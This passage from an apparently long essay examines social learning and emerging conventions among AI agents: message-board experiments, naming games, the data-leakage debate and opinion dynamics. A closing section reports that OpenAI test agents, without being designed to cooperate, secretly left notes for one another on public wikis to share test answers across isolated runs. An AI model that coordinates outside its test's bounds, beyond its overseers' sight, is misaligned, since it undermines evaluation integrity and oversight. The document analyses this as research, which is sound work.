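A score of zero is ambiguous too. When the researchers trained an agent in one small, simple world, its transmission score rose to 0.75 as it learned to follow, approached 1 as it learned to remember, and then fell back towards 0. By then the agent could work out the order by trial and error and no longer needed the expert. Testing only the finished agent would have revealed no sign that it had ever learned from another.

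The best evidence that information passed from expert to agent comes from a two-action test, like the sliding door that great tits could push left or right. An agent can visit the spheres forwards or backwards for the same reward, and the expert demonstrated one direction. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed was in the expert's direction. When the expert demonstrated a wrong route, the agent copied it and kept repeating it after the expert had gone. Bhoopchand and colleagues rightly treat this as a safety problem. It is also strong evidence of copying, because the agent had no other reason to take a route that lost it points.

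The agent may have memorised a path through the landscape or the order of the colours. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres as the expert leaves to find out which. No other agent learned from this one, so transmission stopped after one step. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), by contrast, agents learned from the generation before them.

The half condition needs adapting for language-model agents. If the company hid all messages from a kettle agent halfway through a job, the messages it had already read would still be in its context, so the company would have to restart the agent with only its own notes.

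### A test with almost nothing to learn

A later study, *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025), used the same transmission score and found no social learning. The researchers trained new agents in a game resembling Minecraft, where agents gather materials, make tools and fight zombies. The experts playing alongside them were visible throughout, visible for the first 50 steps of each game, or invisible. The score was −0.056 with a standard training method and −0.010 when the researchers also trained the agents to predict what others nearby would do, each with a margin of error of about 0.08.

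Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods give agents little ability to learn from others, which may be right, but their test could hardly have detected that ability. The experts averaged 15.84 achievements, and agents that never saw an expert averaged 15.44. An agent that matched the expert in the other two conditions would have scored only (15.84 − 15.44)/15.84, or about 0.025, well within the margin of error. The agents also spent little time within sight of one another. When the researchers rewarded them for staying close, they did so but collected fewer achievements.

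The agents did benefit from one another in a different way, by using each other's crafting tables. More than 90% of the time an agent used a table, another agent had built it. This saved the agent from gathering wood, but didn't require it to learn anything from the builder.

Before looking for a tradition, then, researchers should check whether the agents can learn socially when they can observe a peer that knows something they would struggle to find out alone. This ability may depend on which agents they trained with. In *Social-spatial dependencies for learning visual navigation* (2026), agents trained among five others typically came to rely on them to navigate only if at least two of the five took direct routes.

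The capacity to learn from others can be very simple. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners searching a grid of 100 squares for rewards, with an expert present for the first ten episodes and absent for the next ten. The learners did not try to infer what the expert wanted or believed. Some tended to move towards the expert, while others gave extra value to moves they had seen it make. Both kinds beat the best solo learners while the expert was present, and most also ended up valuing the squares more like the expert did.

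After the researchers removed the expert, the learners that had moved towards it without keeping an internal map of the grid did worse than comparable solo learners. Those that had moved towards it and built a map kept improving and overtook all the others. The researchers programmed the copying into these learners, so the simulations can't show that any real agent copies this way, but they do show that an investigator of AI traditions need not first prove that agents understand one another.

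### Five copies and a message board

In the message-board experiment mentioned earlier, Eichhorn and colleagues gave each of five agents eight hidden functions. Each function turned six input numbers into one output, but only three of the six affected the output. An agent could choose a few sets of six numbers, see the outputs, and then write code to predict the output for sets it had not tried.

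The score for each function was 1/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the average squared error of the predictions. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always answers zero scores about 0.5. Agents received no reward for helping others. In half of the runs, the instructions included one extra sentence announcing a shared message board, but did not state that other agents existed or that anyone should post.

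The researchers tested 13 models in this way, with ten runs in each condition. In these runs all five agents had the same eight functions and could query each one eight times.

| Model | Score alone | Score with board | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 0.629 | 0.943 | 28.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.679 | 0.783 | 35.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.652 | 0.765 | 27.7 |
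| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.617 | 0.629 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.583 | 0.583 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.577 | 0.578 | 0 |

Only Argon, Astra and Sol improved by more than 0.03. If Argon's errors were the same for every function, its average squared error would have fallen by about 90%, from 0.59 to 0.06. Shared training cannot explain these improvements, because each agent had the same weights with and without the board.

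Four models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) never posted, and their scores did not change detectably when the board was available. Merely telling an agent about a board therefore does not seem to make it better at fitting functions.

Posting did not guarantee that anyone learned anything either. Fable agents typically checked the board while it was empty, solved the problem alone, and posted a summary at the end. With eight queries per function, only 4% of them read a message from another agent, and with more queries none did. Counting messages would therefore have greatly overstated the agents' exposure to one another's work.

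Argon's agents organised themselves early. In one run, an agent asked the others to "please HOLD your queries" while it tested which inputs mattered, and they waited and then divided up the remaining tests. Astra's agents, given the same functions, first shared results after they had used seven of their eight queries. This difference would explain why Argon's agents gained three times as much from a similar number of messages, though the evidence for it comes from a few runs that the researchers read closely.

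### Scarce data and shared problems

Theories of social learning in animals and people predict that individuals rely on others more when learning alone is hard and when others face the same problem. To test this with five of the models, Eichhorn and colleagues varied the number of queries from 4 to 32 and the number of functions the agents shared from none to all eight.

The evidence was stronger for the prediction about shared problems. All four models that communicated posted more when the agents shared functions, although the overall effect was statistically clear only for Astra. With 16 queries, Sol's agents posted about 3.5 messages per run before first reading a peer's message, whether or not they shared any functions. After that, they posted about 8 more messages if they shared no functions and 32 more if they shared all eight. So the agents seem to have responded to whether the messages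 were useful.

The results for scarcity were more mixed. Fable and GPT-5.6 Terra posted more when they had fewer queries, as predicted, but Sol and Astra posted most with 8 or 16 queries. With only 4 queries, their agents often asked for general advice and didn't notice that they were all working on the same functions. By 32 queries, most of the board's benefit had disappeared, since an agent could do well enough alone.

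In another experiment, the researchers removed the board and left a note signed by a nonexistent "Agent 006" in a shared folder, asking others to share data. They based this on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents set up their own message board. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in every run with four or eight queries. Of 150 Luna agents, 149 came across the note and none replied. When the folder was empty, no agent of any model tried to communicate. Whether a group starts exchanging messages may therefore depend on both the model and whether someone has already left a message.

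### Why pooled data is not a tradition

Argon's agents learned from one another in the broad sense, since text from their peers changed what they submitted. But most of what they exchanged was data. If five agents each query a function eight times and share the results, each has up to 40 observations instead of eight, so it's no surprise that their predictions improve.

The agents in a group also become more alike when they pool data, because they all get closer to the right answer. A second group with the same functions would converge on the same answer without any contact with the first. Among the great tits, by contrast, each population kept to its own side of the door although both sides worked. Nothing carried over between runs, so Eichhorn and colleagues could not observe a habit persisting.

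Argon's practice of holding queries until one agent has done some tests is a better candidate for a tradition, because it is a way of working that could be useful for any set of functions. But fresh copies of Argon may come up with it every time, in which case its appearance in many groups would reflect shared training.

### Copying instructions from peers

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, studied agents that could copy ways of working. They began with a simpler task, a game with 25 options that gave different average rewards. Ten agents played for 100 rounds, and each could look at a peer's latest choice and its reward. Looking used some of the agent's allowance of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

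In this game, a simple hand-written algorithm earned about 26 points more over the 100 rounds when it could observe peers. Three language models showed no clear benefit for the same number of tokens, and one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, earned about 21% less in total than it did alone. This null result is much more informative than the one from the Minecraft-like game, where there was no proof that agents had anything to gain.

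When GPT-OSS-20B agents copied an option, it was better than the best they had found themselves in 93% of comparisons. But they stopped trying new options, so the group discovered less. Qwen3-14B agents sometimes reasoned for so long that they ran out of tokens before choosing anything. Fixing either problem still did not give the groups a reliable advantage over agents working alone.

In the main experiment, agents wrote and revised "skill files", written procedures that an agent reads before doing a task. The tasks required answers that met several conditions at once. Five agents running on the same model started with the same file and had 49 rounds to revise their files, test them, or copy one from a peer. For the same number of tokens, groups that could copy were more accurate than solo agents by 0.14 percentage points with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 points with GLM-5.3-Flash. Neither difference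 was statistically significant. But copying helped GLM improve sooner, and it let GPT-OSS use about a third fewer tokens in learning.

Still, the files spread. By the end, 83% of the skills in use among GPT-OSS agents and 57% among GLM agents had a history in which one agent revised a file, another copied it, and an agent then revised it again. Jha and colleagues also traced each file back to the first revision it came from. Five solo agents ended up with about five separate lines of descent, as expected. Five agents that could copy files averaged one line for GPT-OSS and about two for GLM.

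This is closer to a tradition than anything on the message board, even though the board improved scores far more. A tradition does not have to be useful, as the chimpanzees with grass in their ears showed. Because the researchers logged every copy, they did not need to infer transmission from social ties. The copying was partly automatic, since observing a peer added an exact copy of its file to the agent's collection. But the agents chose whether to observe a peer, which file to use, and what to change.

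However, two files can descend from the same revision and still contain mostly different instructions. Separate groups could also each descend from a single file and end up working the same way. The same five agents took part throughout, so no newcomer had to learn the group's way of working.

Either experiment could be extended to test for a tradition. On the message board, researchers could give some groups Argon's practice of waiting for one agent's tests, and give others a practice of dividing the queries equally from the start. As with the kettle phrases, they would first have to check that the two are evenly matched. Each round would use new functions, so old data would be useless and only the way of working could carry over. Fresh copies would gradually replace the original agents, and researchers would delete the founders' messages so that newcomers couldn't learn directly from them.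 If the groups still worked differently, the later agents must have learned their practice from other learners.

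## Naming games between language models and the data leakage objection

In a naming game, players try to agree on a name for something without a leader and without seeing what the whole group is doing. If the names are letters, Q will do as well as M, just as a great tit could reach its mealworm by pushing the door either way. Experiments with people, first published in 2015, found that groups can settle on a shared name in this way. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) played the game with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, and *Science Advances* published the study in 2025.

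### How the game works

The standard group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. Each game went as follows:

1. A program picked two agents at random.
2. Each agent read the rules, a list of ten letters in a freshly shuffled order, and a record of its own last five games, including what it and its partners had chosen.
3. Both agents chose a letter at the same time.
4. If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points. If not, each lost 50.
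5. The result went into both agents' records, pushing out the oldest game once a record was full.

The instructions described a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2". They did not mention a group or explain that the partner would keep changing. Agents earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

Two agents choosing at random from ten letters match about one time in ten. But groups running on Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on a single letter within 15 rounds, each with as many games as there were agents. Groups running on the older Llama 2 70B took longer. Larger groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, and so did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

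### A preference that no single agent has

The groups settled on some letters more often than others. Sometimes the agents' shared training is enough to explain this, without any interaction between them. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, most chose A before playing a single game, and their groups settled on A.

Cases in which agents have no initial preference are more interesting. Flint Ashery and colleagues offered agents only Q and M, and asked thousands of fresh copies of each model for a first choice. None of the four models showed a statistically significant preference. The researchers then ran 40 groups on each model.

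| Model | Fresh copies choosing M | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, a group's preference for one option that its members do not show when tested alone. Fresh copies of Llama 3 leaned slightly towards Q, but all 40 Llama 3 groups settled on M, so these groups cannot have been amplifying a slight preference that the first-choice test missed.

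The preference appears once agents have a history. In one case, a Llama 3.1 agent says M to a partner who says Q, then switches to Q and meets a partner who says M. After these two failures, it goes back to M on its third turn 84.8% of the time. With the letters reversed, an agent goes back to Q only 45.1% of the time. The two figures would be equal if agents treated the letters alike. These differences accumulate, since each extra M makes the next agent more likely to match on M and keep it.

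The evidence for collective bias is weaker in some cases. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues also count Llama 3's choice between F and J as biased because 24 of 40 groups settled on F, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

### Committed minorities

The last two columns of the table come from an attempt to overturn a convention. The researchers started with a group in which every agent's record contained only one letter, then added agents that always said the other letter. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent games matched on the new letter. In a comparable experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the group.

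The Llama groups gave up Q much more easily than M. A single committed agent among 48 was enough to turn a Llama 3 group from Q to M. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, although every game that any agent could remember had been a successful match on Q. In Llama 2 groups, committed agents had to make up two-thirds of the group to overturn M. Claude was the only model for which both letters were equally hard to overturn, with committed agents needing to make up 21% of the group.

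### The objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the agents had developed a convention. Data leakage occurs when researchers test a model on material it has already seen in training. Language models were presumably trained on many texts about coordination games, including how sensible players act and how such games usually end. An agent that recognises the game can imitate a player who coordinates. If every agent does this, the group will agree, as the literature reports. Someone who sees only the agreement can't tell whether the agents developed a convention through their interactions or reproduced what they had learned in training.

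This argument does not require the model to prefer a particular letter, so checking first choices doesn't answer it. Replacing the letters with meaningless strings, as Flint Ashery and colleagues did in some runs, doesn't answer it either, because the model can still recognise the game from its payoffs. The objection applies equally to any simulation in which language models reproduce a social phenomenon that scientists have already described.

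Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognise the game by showing 14 of them the rules, ten times each. They asked whether the setup resembled a known theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge "globally". Most models identified a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. They were worse at predicting how the game would end, though many did so correctly.

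These answers show less than they seem to. The rules include the payoffs, so a reader who had never heard of coordination games could work out that a winning letter is worth repeating. A model may also recognise a game when asked about it but not use that knowledge while playing. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve smaller models through this game and four others, separately asked them whether they recognised the experiments, and found that recognition did not predict how they behaved.

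Barrie and Törnberg also argued that the memory rule makes agreement trivial. In the classic mathematical naming game, two players who match delete every other word from their vocabularies. Barrie and Törnberg found this rule in the simulation code and pointed out that an agent with one word left will naturally use it again.

The deletion rule seems to belong to the mathematical model that Flint Ashery and colleagues used for comparison, not to the language model agents. If the agents had followed it, the objection would be serious. But in the Llama 3.1 data, some agents' records contain a failure followed by a success, and a deletion rule would have removed the failed word. A 2026 study by the same group also describes the memory as the last five games, with nothing deleted after a match. Oddly, the researchers did not make this point in their reply, and instead defended the rule as a standard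 part of the game.

### The reply

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argued that they had chosen the naming game because leakage matters less in it. In some games, a player can learn what to do from the literature. The researchers suspect, for example, that leakage makes language models unsuitable for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. When they asked models about that game, most answered that they had based their choices on published research. In the naming game, however, an agent cannot learn from a textbook on coordination games whether to choose Q or M.

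They also repeated Barrie and Törnberg's test, this time asking whether the model was playing against one player or a whole population. Every model answered "one player" every time. The agents were therefore probably not reproducing the naming game literature, most of which is about large groups.

Agents can know how to play with a single partner and still fail to reach agreement as a group. Suppose every agent repeats its letter after a match and adopts its partner's letter after a mismatch. If 12 agents are about to say M and 12 are about to say Q, a match changes nothing and a mismatch makes the two agents swap letters, so there will still be 12 of each however many games they play. Llama 3.1 agents followed this rule at least 95% of the time on their second turn, but less consistently on their third. The group can agree only because agents depart from the rule as their records grow.

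Finally, the researchers pointed to the committed minorities. If the agents had been acting out a known ending, they should have stuck to the established letter when a few others kept using a different one. This is a good argument against that explanation, but a weaker one against the idea that training taught the agents to match their partners, because an agent trying to match will also switch once enough of its partners use the new letter.

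### What training taught and what it chose

The dispute is easier to settle by separating the claim that the agents learned to coordinate in training from the claim that training determined which convention they adopted.

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 3.1, before post-training, with two random strings as the names. It hardly reacted to the result of the previous game, choosing the same string between 53% and 71% of the time regardless, whereas the post-trained version repeated a successful letter about 99% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the names differed and the base model ran at reduced numerical precision. But it suggests that the habit of matching came largely from post-training, which also teaches models to follow instructions in general. This is not quite the leakage Barrie and Törnberg had in mind, since a model can follow the rules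 of a game without having read any studies of it. Agents in early tests also sometimes accepted a loss to hurt their partner, which is not how the literature says people play coordination games.

Whether training taught the agents to coordinate matters little for the study of traditions. An investigator looking for a tradition needs to know why a group has one convention and not another. Genes presumably help great tits learn from one another, but nobody concludes from this that genes decide which way a bird pushes the door.

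The reply is only partly right about the second claim. Knowledge of coordination games cannot favour M, but the model's weights still can. All 40 groups running on Llama 3.1 settled on M, and since the rules treat the letters alike, the cause must lie in how that model responds to different histories. The agents in each group had to interact with each other to settle on M, but a second set of agents on the same model would also reach M without any contact with the first.

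Claude's groups are therefore better evidence for something like a tradition, even though the paper presents them as a weak case of collective bias. They had the same weights and instructions, but 26 settled on M and 14 on Q. Only chance and the agents' interactions can explain the differences between groups. Llama 3's 24 to 16 split between F and J is just as useful. Neither experiment replaced the agents with newcomers, so it is unknown whether these local conventions would have outlasted the agents that formed them.

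Bin Tareaf's experiments show how easily researchers can mistake a shared preference for a negotiated agreement. He first gave all 24 agents the same ten names in the same order. In five models whose full records he kept, the agents matched in each of the first twenty games, always on the first name in the list, so they had nothing to negotiate. He then shuffled the list separately for each agent, as Flint Ashery and colleagues had done from the start. Seven of the eight models he tested this way still agreed in every run, but most took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. They usually settled on the same name as before, so they preferred the name itself and not just its place in the list.

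In another version, Bin Tareaf rewarded agents for choosing different names. Conventions still formed even though agreeing lost them points, so the agents were not following the incentives. They may have been repeating the game's usual outcome, as Barrie and Törnberg suspect, or they may all have been choosing a favourite name regardless of the rules. Either way, this is the best support so far for taking training seriously as a rival explanation, at least in small models. All twelve models could run on a single consumer graphics card, and the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

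### Following the majority when the names keep changing

Repeatedly swapping the names is one way to keep preferences learned in training from deciding the winner. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) used this method in a different game. The agents began evenly split between two opinions, with labels such as "k" and "z". At each step, the researchers showed one agent a list of everyone else's current opinions and asked which it wanted to support. Agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing, and no instruction to follow the majority. The researchers swapped the two labels at random during the run, so a model that favoured "k" would support different sides at different times.

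They describe the average opinion with a number *m*, which is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone supports the first option. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is roughly

P(*m*) = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The same equation describes how atoms line up in a magnet. If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, *m* is 0.2. An agent with β = 0 ignores the others and chooses the first option half the time. With β = 1 it does so 60% of the time, about what it would do if it copied one other agent at random, and with β = 3 it does so 77% of the time. A majority force above 1 thus amounts to conformity of the kind that Aplin's team reported in great tits.

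A lasting majority can form only if β is above 1. To reach full agreement in a reasonable time, a group of *N* agents needs a β of about half the natural logarithm of *N*, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models β fell as the group grew, so agreement became very unlikely above a certain size. The estimated limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000.

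*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes these limits to how well a model can detect a slight majority in a long list. When three-quarters of the agents were on one side, agents followed the majority perfectly at every group size. If this explanation is right, a large group may struggle to form a convention but have little trouble keeping one. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three newer models in groups of 20 to 500 and found that the majority force stayed the same or rose slightly with group size, so the old limits may not apply to them.

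Since the labels kept changing, a preference for one of them cannot explain which side won. The agents' habit of following the majority came from training, and early chance events determined which side became the majority. An agent remembers nothing and does not see its own previous opinion, so each update is like replacing it with a newcomer that reads what the others currently support. A convention that survives many updates has in a sense survived the replacement of every agent. But an agent that retains nothing has hardly learned anything, and Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, cautions that the results do not show that the agents learned from one another.

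### Larger groups are more predictable

Group size has a different effect in the naming game, where the names stay fixed. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to about 10,000 agents choosing between two words, such as "her" and "his". Running a language model for every move would have been far too expensive, but an agent that remembers up to five games can have only 1,365 possible records. The researchers measured each model's probability of choosing either word for every record, then used these probabilities to simulate the groups. The simulations closely matched games played directly by the models.

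Researchers tested 11 pairs of words on four models. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference the agents already had and sometimes produced one where there had been none. It could also reverse a preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents, for example, favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The word a group settled on also depended on the model. Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although individual agents on all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies.

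As groups grew, the outcome became more certain. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no initial preference, but their groups leaned towards "African":

| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" | Chance that two separate groups settle on different words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 48% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 40% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 4% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | about 0% |

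A few chance matches early on can lead a small group to settle on either word, but in a large group these chance effects average out and the model's slight asymmetries decide the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain varied from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama groups never agreed on a word.

This creates a problem for anyone who uses fresh copies to rule out shared training. Suppose a solitary agent is equally likely to write "the kettle is on" or "the pot is on", but every group of a thousand ends up with "kettle" because the agents influence one another and their weights determine which phrase they settle on. The baseline rate of 50% suggests that training favours neither phrase, while the agreement between groups that have never met suggests that it favours "kettle". To discover what happened, an investigator has to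 test copies that have already read various mixtures of both phrases, much as Flint and colleagues tested every possible record.

### Measuring influence and built-in bias together

Researchers can tabulate every possible history of letters or paired words, but not of conversations, so *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) uses a statistical model to estimate how much agents influence each other. The researchers took two agents running on the same model and gave each an opinion about a statement such as "Climate change is an important issue to address", on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The agents then argued for five rounds. After each round, the researchers asked each agent for its opinion and kept the question and answer out of its memory.

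Two agents can end up closer together without persuading each other. If one starts at +2 and the other at 0, they might meet at +1 because each moved towards its partner. But if the model's default position is −1, both might drift there regardless of what the other says. Starting both agents at +2 helps to separate the two explanations. Because they start with the same opinion, a shared drift to −1 can't be the result of each moving towards the other.

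Brockers and colleagues therefore varied the starting opinions and modelled each agent's change of opinion as the sum of several pulls:

- *Interaction*: towards the partner's current opinion.
- *Topic bias*: towards a fixed point for that topic, which the statistical model estimates from the data.
- *Agreement bias*: towards agreeing with any statement, which the researchers detected by also asking about its negation.
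- *Anchoring bias*: towards the opinion with which the first speaker opened.

Each pull is proportional to the remaining distance and can weaken as the conversation goes on. Across 12 topics and six models, most of the change happened in the first round or two. Topic bias was the strongest influence for most models, followed by interaction. Opinions drifted toward a position that largely matched what the model said when the researchers asked it alone. In discussions of familiar subjects, shared training may therefore explain more of the agreement between agents than their conversation does, though interaction still has a measurable effect.

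The researchers also changed the training itself, which is something like altering an animal's genes and watching whether its habits change. They sorted Telegram messages about climate change into five levels of opinion and fine-tuned a separate copy of one model, Mixtral, on 725 messages from each level. The agents then converged closer to the opinion in the training messages, even when those messages contained misinformation. If two agents running on such a copy agreed after a long exchange of arguments, an observer who read only the transcript might attribute the agreement to the arguments when it came mostly from the fine-tuning.

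## OpenAI's test agents on German wikis

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left notes for one another on a few small German wikis, websites whose pages any visitor can edit. Unlike in the naming games, nobody chose what each agent would read. Most of the notes were on DSEWiki, a dormant site for software developers. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the first postings there to 24 May and the main burst to the week from 16 June, when agents made about 13,000 edits.

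Each agent had to answer a question by finding a number on a public statistics website. After a pause, typically of ten to ninety minutes, it received a variation of the same question. Each test had five or six rounds. OpenAI ran many copies of each task at about the same time, so an agent in its fourth round could write down the questions it had faced and its answers, and an agent still in its second round could read them. When the test ended, the software destroyed the agent's workspace, and the agent kept no memory of the test.

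OpenAI had not intended the agents to cooperate. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. Four independent researchers, with help from the wiki's operator, recovered every edit from the server logs, including edits to pages that a volunteer moderator had deleted. They published the record on 4 September. De Marzo and colleagues then used it to study how far the agents copied what they saw.

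### What each agent could have read

The record gives the username and time of every edit, the lines the agent added, and the full text of the page afterwards. Agents could find one another's notes only on the page they were editing and in what De Marzo and colleagues call the feed, a list of the latest edits across the whole wiki. The wiki had no directory of pages, and 88% of its pages had no links from other pages. A researcher can therefore reconstruct nearly everything on the wiki that an agent might have read before it wrote.

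Field biologists rarely have such data. Researchers studying lobtail feeding knew which whales surfaced together, but they could not know whether one had ever seen another feed. The 1999 chimpanzee survey compared seven communities, whereas the wiki had 679 pages about test questions, and the agents on each page could have developed their own habits. Turnover was also fast. The median time between a username's first and last edit was two hours, but pages stayed up for about fifteen days before the moderator deleted them, so most agents could read notes by agents that no longer existed.

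De Marzo and colleagues limited their main analysis to the 1,201 usernames that wrote at least once on a page about a test question. This excluded, among others, 753 usernames that appeared on 18 June, mostly to post links to a government dataset. Including all usernames did not change the conclusions.

### Choosing a page and a name

About a third of the usernames on the wiki started a new page with their first edit about a question, and the rest added to an existing one. When an agent added to a page it had not used before, that page was in the last 100 lines of the feed 89% of the time. Agents chose a page that took up a fifth of those lines about a fifth of the time.

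Pages that fill the feed usually have many authors already, so De Marzo and colleagues tried to separate the effect of feed visibility from that of past authors. Among pages with a similar number of past authors, a page with ten lines in the feed was about eight times as likely to attract an agent as a page with one line. Among pages with similar numbers of lines, having a few past authors roughly doubled a page's chances, but having fifty was no better than having a few. The researchers conclude that agents went to whatever was visible at the time, whether or not it had been popular.

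The agents' tasks could produce the same pattern without any copying. Suppose a fifth of the agents active one afternoon have questions about data from the OECD, an international economic organisation. They will have made about a fifth of recent edits, mostly on pages about OECD questions. About a fifth of newcomers will also have OECD questions, and will look for those pages because they need the answers. Past authors would matter little, since many of them had other questions. A fairer test would take agents with the same question and see which of several suitable pages they chose. The wiki had about 17 pages for each family of tasks, so the record may well allow this test.

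Agents also had to choose a username, which they built from capitalised pieces, as in OpenAIResearchHelperMay08. The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces, only 256 of them distinct. If "Scout" appeared in two of the last ten names, about two in ten newcomers would use it too. The names on the page where an agent first wrote predicted its name better than the names in the feed did, and names further back in the feed predicted very little.

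This last result is evidence against the simplest rival explanation, that the model tends to produce certain pieces regardless of what other agents chose. An agent that OpenAI runs for research might well call itself "OpenAI" or "Research" without reading anyone else's name. But if each piece had a fixed popularity, older names should predict a newcomer's choice as well as recent ones do. Instead, the popular pieces changed from day to day: many agents used "Watcher" on 17 June and "Feb" a day later, and by 20 June "OECD" and "Scout" had become common. De Marzo and colleagues write that nothing distinguished the popular pieces except that somebody used them first. That is hard to accept for "OECD", because the OECD was one of the sources of the test questions, but "Scout" is a more promising candidate for copying.

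### A neutral model of names

De Marzo and colleagues used a neutral model to explain how common each piece became. In such a model, individuals copy one another at random and occasionally invent something new, and no option is better or more attractive than any other. Earlier researchers had used neutral models for baby names, pottery decorations and pop songs. If a neutral model fits the data on baby names, for example, it can explain why some names are popular without assuming that people choose them for their meaning or prestige.

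In the wiki version, each newcomer builds a name from three pieces. For each piece, it has a 93% chance of copying from one of the last thirty names and otherwise invents a new one. The simulation produced 252 different pieces, compared with 256 on the wiki. Its most popular piece appeared in 477 names, and the wiki's appeared in 432.

The researchers chose the figure of 7% to produce these matches, so the matches are weaker evidence for the model than they appear. The first follows from arithmetic, since 1,201 newcomers with three pieces each have 3,603 pieces, and 7% of those is about 252. The model also reproduces the frequencies of all the other pieces fairly well, which is a better test.

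Even then, a good fit to a neutral model shows only that copying is enough to explain the frequencies. Language typically has a few very common items and many rare ones, and agents that never read each other's names could produce the same pattern if their model strongly preferred a few pieces. To show that copying produced the pattern, researchers need to know that an agent's choice depended on what it had read.

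### Seventeen choices of wording

De Marzo and colleagues came closest to testing this with the agents' wording. They found 17 conventions in which two alternative forms served the same purpose, recorded which form each username used first, and compared that choice with the forms already on the page. The table gives the slope of this relationship, which would be 1 if agents used each form in proportion to its share of the page and 0 if the page made no difference.

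| Kind of convention | Number studied | Example | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | 2 | "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round | 0.94 |
| Typographic habits | 8 | "1,234" or "1234" | 0.86 |
| Near-synonyms | 7 | "relay" or "bridge" | 0.79 |

In 348 cases, most of the examples on the page used one form while most of the recent examples elsewhere used the other. The agent used the page's more common form 72% of the time. When an agent had already used one form and then wrote on a page where the other was more common, it switched to the page's form 77% of the time for near-synonyms and about half the time for coined names and typographic habits.

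The slopes probably overstate the copying, because each seems to combine all the conventions of one kind. Suppose agents never copy, but on every page they write "1,234" with a comma 95% of the time and "we" instead of "I" 5% of the time. Each convention will then be about as common in new text as in the existing text, so a graph plotting new use against existing use for both conventions will have a slope close to 1. Researchers can avoid this by analysing each convention separately, which De Marzo and colleagues also did.

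### The copying equation

For each convention, they described the probability that an agent writes form A as

P(A) = *m*_A + (1 − *m*_A − *m*_B) × *x*

where *x* is the share of form A among the examples in view. If the page shows only form B, then *x* is 0 and the agent still writes A with probability *m*_A. If the page shows only A, the agent still writes B with probability *m*_B. These are the two baseline rates, and De Marzo and colleagues interpret them as the agent's own habits. What remains, 1 − *m*_A − *m*_B, measures how strongly the agent follows the page. If agents ignored the page completely, the two baseline rates would add up to 1.

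On average, the rates added up to 0.09 for coined names, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for typographic habits, which corresponds to slopes of 0.91, 0.77 and 0.72 within a single convention. These slopes are lower than those in the table, especially for typographic habits, but still high, so the relationship between an agent's wording and its page does not come only from combining different conventions.

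The equation also predicts where a population will end up. The share of A stops changing when agents write A exactly as often as they see it, so that P(A) = *x*. Putting *x* on the left-hand side and rearranging gives

*x* = *m*_A / (*m*_A + *m*_B)

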